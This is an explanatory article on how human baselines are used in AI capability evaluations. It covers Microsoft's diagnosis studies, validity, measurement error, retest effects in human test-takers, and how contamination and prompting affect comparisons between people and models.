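# Human baselines in AI capability evaluations: practice effects, comparison groups and pass marks

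## What is a human baseline, and when is the comparison valid?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, called baseliners, on the tasks given to an AI model. Researchers and AI companies use baselines to make sense of a model's score. For example, a score of 60% on a set of biology questions is hard to interpret without knowing how biologists do on the same set. Most claims that a model has reached or passed "human level" rest on comparing its scores or completion times with people's. Psychologists and examiners have been comparing test scores for more than a century, and much of what they learned about the pitfalls also applies to comparisons between people and AI models.

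In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software in which a language model plays a panel of physicians who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the underlying figures as 83.2% for the system and 36.1% for the physicians, on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

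*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the study a year earlier and reported a larger lead. The system scored between 80% and 85.5%, depending on its configuration, and the physicians averaged 19.9%. The lead then shrank from a factor of four to 2.3, almost entirely because the physicians' scores rose. The obvious explanation is that physicians could consult reference materials in the later version, while in 2025 the researchers told them to use no outside resources. A different group of physicians could also account for part of the rise.

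Before believing either headline, a reader needs to know who took the test, how prepared they were, what conditions they worked under, and how the researchers measured success. Most of this information is in the 2025 paper.

The baseliners were 21 physicians practising in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and a generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that the later version also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases.

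Preparation includes professional training and familiarity with the test itself, because people tend to score higher when they repeat a test or take a similar one. The physicians worked through an average of 36 cases each and never learned which of their diagnoses were right. Microsoft's team developed the orchestrator using 248 of the 304 cases and kept the newest 56 hidden until it had settled its methods. The physicians saw only cases from those 56.

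Physicians and models both started from a two- or three-sentence case summary. They then requested further information from a "Gatekeeper", a language model that had the full case file and released a finding only when asked for it. The physicians had no time limit and spent 11.8 minutes per case on average, but the researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged some haste. The researchers banned search engines because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer.

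Another language model scored each diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would then stay largely the same. A different threshold could have changed both percentages.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, a developer that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, their scores, the resources they had, and any difference between their test and the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *Sequential Diagnosis*, a 2025 medical study, reports unusually full details of its baseline, including a difference between the physicians' test and the AI systems'. Its headline accuracy figures cover all 304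 cases for the AI systems but only the newest 56 for the physicians. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the mismatch probably understates their lead a little.

### Validity and reliability

Readers care about the score on these 304 cases mainly as evidence of skill at diagnosis, which they cannot observe directly. Psychologists call this kind of ability a construct, meaning the thing a test is supposed to measure, as distinct from the score.

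Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so a test is valid only in relation to the conclusions people draw from it. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued for this view, and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies issue jointly, adopt it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies it to AI with an example from mathematics. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its score is reasonable evidence that it will also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Concluding from the same score that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert needs far more support, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and a grasp of one's own thinking, and olympiad problems reveal little about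 these.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom disagrees. He holds that a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which makes validity a fact about the test. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, takes Borsboom's condition as the definition and Messick's gathering of evidence as the practical way to check it, since different causes can produce identical scores. The causal condition is demanding for a human baseline. On a diagnosis test, skill at diagnosis has to explain both why some physicians outscore others and why the model outscores the physicians. Whether one set of tasks can meet both requirements is the problem of measurement invariance, which has its own literature.

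Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement would give the same score. A reliable test may still not support the conclusion people want to draw. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark with very stable scores, where the ranking of models hardly changes between runs. But its makers took the problems from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones with that site in their training data, so the scores reflect memorised solutions.

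Graders can also be more or less reliable. Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians regrade 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones, then measured agreement with the automated judge using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The physicians disagreed with the judge five times in all and thought it too strict in four of those cases. Errors of that size and direction could not have produced the system's lead.

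### How much error a score contains

Classical test theory, which goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, treats a score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

"True score" has a technical meaning here. It is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, with no learning or fatigue in between. Error is whatever separates one sitting from that average, such as a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep or a draw of cases that happens to suit. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with true scores, and it follows that the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. The errors account for the remaining share, 1 − reliability, and a square root turns that variance back into points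 on the test:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far scores typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the scores 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the mean is 20, the squared distances average 50, and the SD is about 7.1.

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.09, or 4.5 points. If someone scores 120, the 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 111 to 129. Comparing two people involves the error in both scores, so the standard error of the difference is 4.5 × √2, or about 6.4 points. Even on a fairly good test like this one, a six-point gap between two people could easily be due to chance.

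The formula covers only random error. A model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score every time it takes the test, so repeating the test will not expose the problem. Classical test theory counts this inflation as part of the model's true score. High reliability and narrow error bars are therefore weak evidence of validity.

### One score, two readings

The best of the 21 physicians diagnosed 41% of the cases correctly. How good is that?

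A norm-referenced reading ranks a score against those of a norm group, the people whose scores define what counts as average, high or low. The usual measure is the percentile rank, the percentage of the norm group with lower scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the mean has a percentile rank of about 84. This physician outscored 20 of the 21, for a percentile rank of 95 within the group.

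A criterion-referenced reading compares the same score with a fixed standard for what a person must do, which in this case is to name the disease precisely enough that treatment would be about right. By that standard, the physician failed in 59% of cases.

Both readings are correct, and they answer different questions. They also behave differently when the norm group changes. Against the later study's physicians, who had reference materials and averaged 36.1%, a score of 41% would be only slightly above the mean, assuming the cases were comparable. The 59% of missed cases would remain 59%. (The 41% is itself uncertain: if this physician took the average number of cases, 36, the draw of cases alone gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points.)

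The distinction also applies to models. "More than twice as accurate as general physicians" is a norm-referenced statement, so it depends on which physicians were tested. "Correct in 83.2% of cases" is closer to a criterion-referenced statement, although it holds only for similar cases. A model may outrank every baseliner on a hard test without meeting the standard a hospital would require, or meet that standard on an easy test while ranking below the average person. Someone has to set the standard, and human exams express it as a pass mark.

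### Three claims that a baseline may have to support

People use human baselines to argue that a model scores higher than humans on a test, that it has more of the ability the test is meant to measure, or that it could do the related job. These claims need quite different evidence, but commentary tends to move from one to another as if they were the same.

The most modest of these claims is that a model scores higher. It requires the same tasks and scoring for both sides, disclosed conditions, and enough people and tasks to rule out error as the cause of the gap. It also helps to rule out contamination, meaning test questions or their answers in the model's training data, because a contaminated model may score higher without being more capable. The medical study does well on all of these points. Most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about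 as well on them as on the older ones. The gap in the 2025 version was 60 points, far larger than the 95% margin of error for a score of 80% on 56 cases, which is roughly 10 points either way.

UA.News reports that GPT-5 reached 78.9% in the later version with a short prompt and no orchestrator, so most of the lead comes from the underlying model.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test in which Mercor, a recruiting firm, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reports that there were four tasks, that the accountants were licensed and had 5.5 years' experience on average, and that individual scores ranged from 0% to almost 90%. The model's lead over the average is large, but the average itself is a rough figure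 because there were only 12 people and four tasks, and the scores varied so widely. Mercor also has a commercial interest in benchmarks.

A wider gap on the same test does little to support the claim that the model has more of the ability, because that claim is about a construct. It needs evidence that the tasks cover the ability, that the result recurs on other tests of the same ability, and that the scores are not explained by something else, such as recall of published cases. Microsoft's later study provides some evidence that the result recurs. On 325 emergency department cases from a separate database, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, IBTimes UK reports. The system's lead narrowed from 47 points to about 34.

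Coverage is the weaker part. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a benign complaint, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, so neither the physicians nor the models had to draw a usable history out of a frightened or confused patient, which is a large part of diagnosis. The researchers banned reference materials to measure the physicians' own diagnostic capability, but a doctor who reasons well and would look up a rare disease loses marks for not remembering it. If diagnostic skill includes knowing what to look up, the 36.1% is a better estimate of it than the 19.9%.

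Claiming that the model could do the job requires evidence from the job itself, covering ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions, the duties the test left out, the consequences of mistakes, and a comparison with whoever does the work now. For the hardest diagnoses, that is a team that includes specialists, and Nori and colleagues ask whether such a team would be the proper comparison. They also list factors the benchmark leaves out, including the discomfort and risk of tests and the delay before results arrive. Microsoft plans a more relevant study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside standard treatment and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. That comparison will not establish whether patients fare better.

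Mercor makes the same distinction for accountants. Its tasks consisted of following strict instructions and extracting figures from large files, which suits current models. It tested no one on talking to clients or working with colleagues. Barton begins by observing that benchmark scores have risen sharply while AI has added little, if anything, to measured productivity growth in the United States. Slow adoption might explain this, as might benchmarks that leave out much of the work.

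### How often benchmark papers include a baseline

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. The 29 reviewers recorded what each paper set out to measure, its tasks and metrics, and its conclusions. They found that 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the papers a reader cannot easily tell whether a higher score could be due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, which are the kind relevant to claims about jobs.

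These percentages are approximate because the review's coding was only moderately reliable. For the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including Mercor's.

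## How much do people improve when they take a test again?

People usually score higher the second time they take a test, even without any teaching in between. Psychologists call this the practice effect or the retest effect. It matters for human baselines because many baseliners meet a type of task for the first time during the evaluation, so they may score lower than they would on a retest a week later. On ordinary ability tests the average gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), enough to change a pass rate noticeably.

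### How large the gain is

Most of the evidence comes from tests of reasoning, memory and similar abilities that consist of many short questions. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with a total of 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations (SD). Researchers express gains in SDs to combine results from tests marked on different scales. Typically they subtract the average first score from the average second score and divide by the SD of the first scores. On a test with an SD of 15, 0.26 SD is about four points.

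A third attempt brings a further gain, usually a smaller one. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* (Puddey, Mercer and colleagues, 2014) cites Hausknecht's estimates as roughly a quarter of an SD at the second attempt and another fifth at the third. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 122 studies of 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third attempt. Scores on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, seem to take slightly longer to level off. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found that scores rose by 0.28 SD at the second attempt and kept rising until the fourth.

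Response times, by contrast, showed no sign of levelling off over four attempts in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018), which pooled 36 studies of people repeating tasks that call for quick responses. Compared with the first attempt, response times were 0.24 SD shorter at the second, 0.37 SD shorter at the third and 0.50 SD shorter at the fourth. One likely reason is that someone who already answers every question correctly can still get faster. Few of the studies went beyond two attempts, so the later figures are less certain.

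The usual description of such learning is the power law of practice:

time on attempt *n* = time on the first attempt × *n*^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* measures how fast a person learns. If *b* is 0.2, the second attempt takes 87% as long as the first, the fourth 76% and the eighth 66%. Each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by the same proportion, so the early attempts produce the largest improvements.

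Results vary widely around these averages. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and estimated a gain of about two thirds of an SD at each repeat. So a researcher cannot correct a particular baseline for practice simply by adding 0.25 SD.

### Same questions or new ones, soon or years later

People improve more when they see the same questions again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews the research and puts the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical test forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms, which use different questions of equal difficulty. More than half of the gain therefore remains when people can't rely on remembered answers.

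How different the new questions are also matters. If a test developer changes only surface features, such as the names and objects in a problem that needs the same steps to solve, people often gain almost as much as they would on an identical test. They seem to learn how a type of question works as well as what the answers are. (A model's prior exposure to test questions raises a similar problem.)

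The practice effect fades slowly. In the analysis of response times, waiting a year instead of retesting at once reduced the gain by only about 0.05 SD. At that rate, the gain would take nearly five years to disappear. Scharfen and colleagues, in their working-memory paper, give estimates for other tests that range from about two to thirteen years. A baseliner who took a similar test at university may therefore still have a slight advantage.

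Practice effects have been a particular problem in studies of ageing, because researchers test the same people repeatedly over years. If someone's reasoning declines by 0.3 SD between two tests and practice adds 0.3 SD, their score will stay the same and the decline will be hidden. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, point out that researchers often ignored practice because they assumed its effect was small or short-lived, although gains can average 0.40 SD or more. Retesting people after a short interval, such as a week, helps to separate the effects of practice and ageing, because people age very little in that time.

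Preparation before the first attempt can have similar effects. Sommer and Arendasy distinguish three kinds. Explaining the format and procedure of a test makes people less anxious but has a negligible effect on their scores. Working through sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 SD, and coaching by an instructor raises them by 0.33 to 0.64 SD. A report that baseliners "received training" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

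### What a quarter of an SD does to ranks and pass rates

Suppose first-attempt scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, and everyone gains 0.25 SD, or 3.75 points, on the second attempt. The average person's score then rises from 100 to 103.75, which moves them from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of first-time takers.

Now set the pass mark at 115, which is 1 SD above the first-attempt mean. About 16% of people pass at the first attempt. At the second attempt the mean is 103.75, so the pass mark is only 11.25 points, or 0.75 SD, above it, and 23% pass. In general:

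pass rate = 1 − Φ((pass mark − mean) / SD)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z SDs above its mean. The same gain has a larger proportional effect when the pass mark is higher:

| Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Increase in number passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first-attempt mean | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 SD above it | 16% | 23% | 43% |
| 2 SD above it | 2.3% | 4.0% | 76% |

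A gain of 3.75 points is hard to detect in one person because it is smaller than the standard error of measurement in the earlier example (4.5 points). Many people will score lower on their second attempt by chance. In the average of a large group, these errors mostly cancel out and the gain remains. A model that scores 115 would outrank 84% of these people on their first attempt and 77% on their second.

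### A medical admission test

Medical and dental schools in Australia and New Zealand selected students partly on the Undergraduate Medicine and Health Sciences Admission Test (UMAT), a three-hour multiple-choice exam. Its three sections tested logical reasoning, understanding people, and non-verbal reasoning. Puddey and colleagues traced all 135,833 candidates who took it between 2000 and 2012, of whom 18,328 (13.5%) sat it more than once. The scoring scale had changed several times, so the researchers compared percentile ranks within each year's cohort instead of raw scores.

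Resitters rose by an average of 10.7 percentile points between their first and second attempts. About 71% improved and 29% did worse. The researchers estimate that a candidate who began at the 50th percentile would have reached the 60th at the second attempt and the 63rd at the third. Further attempts did not raise the total score. Non-verbal reasoning scores improved only between the first and second attempts, while logical reasoning scores kept improving over several resits.

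These ranks are hard to convert into SDs, because the same gain in score moves a person past more people near the middle of a bell curve than near the ends. Puddey and colleagues put the first gain at about 0.4 SD, but their example of a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile corresponds to 0.25 SD. Both figures are within the range of the meta-analyses.

At their first attempt, candidates who later resat had done worse in logical reasoning than those who sat once, with an average percentile of 47.4 against 52.3. They had also done worse in understanding people, but slightly better in non-verbal reasoning. Men, younger candidates and those who spoke a language other than English at home were more likely to resit. The odds of resitting were 3.6 times as high for candidates from New Zealand. Many students there take the test in their last year of school and again in their first year at university,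 when they apply for medicine.

Because candidates choose whether to resit, some of the gain could come from regression to the mean. In classical test theory, a low score often reflects both lower ability and bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur. On a test with a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, the best prediction for someone who scores 80 is 84 next time, because the 20-point shortfall shrinks to 0.8 × 20, or 16. People who resit after a disappointing result will therefore improve on average even if practice has no effect.

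UMAT candidates who scored in the lowest quarter at their first attempt rose by 16.2 percentile points when they retook the test, and those in the highest quarter fell by 1.4. If regression to the mean moved the two groups equally far in opposite directions and practice helped both equally, practice would account for a gain of 7.4 points, the midpoint of the two changes. This rough calculation probably understates the effect of practice, because candidates near the top have little room to rise.

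Puddey and colleagues dealt with the problem by including candidates' first scores in a regression model of their gains. Each additional percentile point at the first attempt predicted a gain 0.26 points smaller. They then added the number of years between attempts, followed by age, gender, language, school and country. Each additional year between attempts was associated with a gain about 0.9 points smaller, and candidates aged 20 to 30 gained about 9 points less than those aged 16 or under. The full model explained only 12.2% of the variation in gains, so it predicts individual candidates' improvement poorly.

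Other evidence also suggests that most of the average gain was not regression to the mean. On their first attempt, the resitters averaged between 47 and 54 in each of the three sections, close to the middle of the cohort, so regression could have moved their averages only slightly. Puddey and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of two earlier studies; the reanalysis attributed less than 10% of the practice effect to regression.

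The model cannot show how much the other 117,505 candidates would have gained if they had come back. The resitters may have been more motivated, and they had more time to study. Coaching could also have contributed. In one survey 56% of candidates had received some, although the studies that Puddey and colleagues review found little effect outside the non-verbal section. Resitting was closer to routine for the New Zealanders, and after adjustment they gained 1.2 points more than the Australians, so there is no sign that resitting by choice produced the gain. But many of the New Zealanders had also spent a year on a university biomedical course.

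### Is the first score or the later one more valid?

If baseliners score higher the second time they take a test, the researcher must decide which average better represents their ability. That depends on why the scores rose. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) groups the possible causes into three types: growth in the ability itself, a reduction in obstacles unrelated to it, and growth in skills specific to the test.

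If the practice people get from taking a test improves the ability it measures, each score is valid for the time at which the person took the test, and the person was slightly more able the second time.

People can score below their ability on a first attempt because they are anxious, don't know the format or misunderstand a rule. If they improve because these problems have eased, the later score is more valid and a first-attempt baseline is too low.

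People may also learn tricks that work only on this kind of test, such as eliminating wrong options without solving the problem, or they may remember particular questions. In either case, the first score is more valid because the later one includes the effects of learning that is of little use elsewhere.

Growth in the ability itself is the least supported explanation for gains from retesting. Sommer and Arendasy report that these gains do not carry over to broader abilities. For example, someone who gets better at number series by repeating them does not seem to get better at reasoning in general. Lievens and colleagues also thought it unlikely that simply retaking a test could improve a complex ability.

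Evidence is mixed on whether people improve on a retest because obstacles such as anxiety hold them back less. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) gave people a figural matrices test seven times. In each question, participants see a grid of shapes and choose the one that completes the pattern. At each session, they also answered questions about their fear of failure. Anxious people tend to do worse on tests. This could be because anxiety interferes with their thinking or because less able people have more reason to worry. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these two explanations.

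They found interference from anxiety in the first two sessions and none after that. It fell most between the first and second sessions, when estimated ability also rose most, by 0.72 SD. But estimated ability kept rising until the fourth session, so anxiety cannot explain the whole effect. Sommer and Arendasy, using a similar model in three studies of other tests, found no interference. Familiarising people with a test beforehand has little effect on their scores, which is further evidence against the obstacle explanation.

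Test-specific skill explains more of the pattern, including the larger gains on identical forms and the gains on new questions that need the same steps. Sommer and Arendasy favour a version called the strategy refinement hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people try out ways of solving a type of question and gradually settle on the ones that work. They learn most from questions they find fairly easy, because these leave them enough attention to notice what worked.

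This leads to two predictions. Able people should gain more from an ordinary test, since they find more of the questions easy, and research supports this. The UMAT's low scorers gained most, but regression to the mean would produce that result anyway. Practice effects should also be smaller if the first test is adaptive, with a computer picking questions that each person has about an even chance of answering correctly. This also turned out to be true, although people who practise sample questions between sessions can still improve.

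Researchers disagree about whether test-specific skill makes later scores less valid. In a study of 941 candidates in a high-stakes setting, Lievens and colleagues found no measurement bias at the first attempt, but found both measurement bias and predictive bias after retesting. Retest scores also reflected general intelligence less and memory more. Sommer and Arendasy cite several studies in which practice did not change how individual questions worked or how tests related to one another. In the wider research on selection, retest scores tend to predict academic and job performance slightly better than first scores do, as one would expect if practice had reduced obstacles to showing ability on the test.

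How much people improve may differ from task to task. In *The Effect of Retest Practice on the Speed-Ability Relationship*, 83 men repeated four response-time tasks over four practice sessions and got faster at all of them. The link between speed and general intelligence became stronger for a continuous attention task and weaker for a letter comparison task, so practice seems to have changed how well these two tasks measure intelligence.

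Results on individual questions can help explain why scores rise. Puddey and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people's second scores rose because they answered more of the easy questions correctly, but no more of the hard ones. This suggests that they made fewer slips without understanding more. A rise on the hard questions would be better evidence of greater competence. The UMAT researchers had only total and section scores, so they could not check this.

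Whether a human baseline should use first attempts or practised scores depends largely on what the comparison is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure general reasoning on unfamiliar problems, a first attempt after clear instructions is probably the better estimate. If it is meant to measure how well professionals do a task they do every week, a first attempt with unfamiliar software will understate their skill, and a practised score is more useful.

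### Experts and longer tasks

None of these meta-analyses covers the hours-long professional tasks that researchers now give to AI models, such as finding a fault in a large program. The UMAT took three hours, but in 2012 it had 136 questions, or about 80 seconds for each, so applying its results to a day of engineering work would be a guess.

There is little evidence on experienced workers, and it concerns tests of knowledge more than the work itself. *Can I retake it?* (Campion, Morgeson and colleagues, 2011) studied 403 employees who took a job-knowledge test for promotion and found that some groups of candidates gained more from retesting than others.

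Two studies of applicants suggest that practice effects extend beyond puzzles. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who could retake identical tests. Their scores rose at both the second and third attempts, on tests of both cognitive ability and oral communication. Puddey and colleagues note that applicants to medical school in Belgium who resat gained about a third of an SD on a science knowledge test and half an SD on a cognitive one, though they could also have studied more science between attempts.

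There are reasons to expect smaller gains from experts on long tasks. Someone who does similar work every day has less to learn about it, and a few minutes of confusion over the instructions matter less in an eight-hour task than in a twenty-minute test. (If the set-up itself takes an hour to learn, that hour can still distort a baseline of completion times.)

There are also reasons to expect larger gains. Experts probably resemble the able test-takers, who benefit more from practice. Practice also seems to help more on complex tasks. In their analysis of response times, Scharfen and colleagues found that times fell by 0.27 SD at the second attempt on complex tasks and by about 0.11 SD on simple ones. The complex tasks were things like putting items in order, which is still much simpler than professional work. Repeating the same long task could help enormously, because a programmer who has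 already found the fault can go straight to it.

A direct test would be to give each expert two different tasks of equal difficulty, with half the group starting on each. Any average improvement from the first task to the second would then be the effect of practice minus any effect of fatigue. Each task takes several hours of expert time, so a large group would be expensive, but in a small group an effect of 0.25 SD would be hard to distinguish from chance.

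The physicians in Microsoft's 2025 diagnosis study, who each worked through dozens of short cases, fall somewhere in between. People can refine their strategies with little or no feedback, so the physicians may have become better at questioning the Gatekeeper, and their average of 19.9% may mix unpractised early cases with practised later ones. The top physician's 41% suggests an SD of roughly 10 percentage points, so a gain of 0.25 SD would add only two or three points to the average, which is small compared with the 60-point gap in the headline comparison.

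## What counts as practice for an AI model?

People usually do better when they retake a test, but a language model usually does not, because its training is over and each new session starts without memory of the last. If researchers give it the same questions a week later, its score will differ only by chance. A model's familiarity with a test can come instead from its training, from worked examples in its prompt, or from software that someone has adapted to the task.

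*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) treats human test practice and a model's exposure through its prompt as versions of the same problem, which is that measuring an ability can change it. Models also change between measurements through routine training, deliberate fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and accidental exposure to test data. Each of these has a rough human counterpart, but a researcher who wants a fair baseline needs to know how the two differ.

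### Familiarity from training

Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is like a candidate seeing the exam paper in advance. But the candidate knows about it and an exam board can investigate, whereas a developer can collect test questions by accident along with billions of web pages, possibly without anyone noticing. Asking the model whether it has seen a question is not a reliable check.

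A model's output occasionally contains evidence that it was trained on benchmark material. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Models receive the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these benchmarks, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while reasoning about a puzzle. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the foundation's prompt had neither named the benchmark nor explained the colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. It does not show that the model had seen the hidden test puzzles, because the published puzzles use the same codes.

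Training on similar tasks is more like working through past papers, on a scale no person could match. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. Most of the test puzzles would then resemble something in training. People take about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so a million of them would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both benchmarks, intentionally or not, and its main evidence is the colour codes.

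Reinforcement learning is closer to practice in a simulator. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process makes successful behaviour more likely. A trainee pilot learns in a broadly similar way, but one flight at a time, while a developer can run thousands of attempts at once. The method works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, so a model may have had a great deal of practice at one kind of task and almost none at another that people would consider similar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models' reasoning depends on what their training covered, while people's reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the domain. That probably overstates the difference, since a physician's diagnostic reasoning also depends on medical knowledge.

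Whether training a model on tasks similar to those in a test gives it an unfair advantage depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model is good at accounting, the training is fair, because human accountants have also spent years doing accounting. The same training would undermine a claim that the model adapts well to unfamiliar problems.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Researchers call a test "zero-shot" if the prompt contains only the task, and "few-shot" if it also contains some solved examples. The solved examples are most like sample questions before an exam, except that a person has to remember what they learned from the samples, while the examples stay in the model's prompt throughout the test. The model retains nothing from them after the session ends.

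Examples can also show a model that it is taking a test. Someone who signs up for a psychology experiment knows that the experimenter wants answers. A model that has only learned to continue text may continue a bare question with a joke or a blank line, since both follow questions on the internet. The researcher Andrew Lampinen made this argument in 2022, alongside a study of a comparison that gave training to the people but not to the models.

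*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested Italian speakers and a small neural network on sentences with one clause nested inside another, like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The reader has to match "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds", and the test varied which nouns were singular and which were plural. The network had been trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. The researchers gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time.

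In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 XL, the largest, made almost no errors when the inner noun and verb were next to each other. When the researchers inserted three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", all four models did worse than chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the other two nouns were plural. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. The researchers concluded that these models were weak at handling nested structure.

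*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of research on what language models know about grammar, points out that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback before the test, while the models had seen no examples and no description of the task. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger and more recent model, a prompt comparable to the people's training, with several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla did better than people even in the hardest conditions. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after their training.

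Differences in preparation could therefore account for much of the original gap. Chinchilla was also a stronger model than GPT-2, but strength alone probably does not explain the result: GPT-3, which was far larger than GPT-2, still failed to beat chance in the same condition when it had no examples. Lampinen's result does not establish that models and people process nested clauses in the same way. The examples might have taught Chinchilla a shortcut, such as making the first verb agree with the second noun, which works for every sentence of this form. (People could have learned the same shortcut from their training.)

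Leaving examples out of the prompt makes sense if the question is what a model has learned in training. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) used zero-shot prompts for this reason, because examples would have mixed what models learn in training with what they can pick up from the prompt. It gave the models almost exactly the instructions that people had received. Zero-shot prompts are harder to defend in a comparison of ability, because people arrive already knowing what experiments are like.

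### Practice trials for models, and hidden practice in people

Some researchers have given models something closer to the practice trials people get. Psychologists measure working memory with the *n*-back test, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did badly at 2-back and 3-back, and concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's.

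Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had not understood the task. They ran 50 sequences of 24 letters for each value of *n*, and asked the models to name the earlier letter and say whether it matched the current one. Before each sequence, the prompt showed a complete solved example. One of the weaker models, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time at 2-back because it kept comparing each letter with the one immediately before it, in effect doing 1-back. An experimenter who saw a person do this would explain the instructions again rather than conclude that the person had a poor memory.

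The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. Hu and Lewis then tested it up to 10-back, with and without a series of examples that progressed from 1-back to the level being tested. The examples raised its accuracy in judging matches from 78.3% to 90.1% at 9-back, and from 71.9% to 84.8% at 10-back. Only eight of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67%, only about five points below Llama's 10-back score without the examples.

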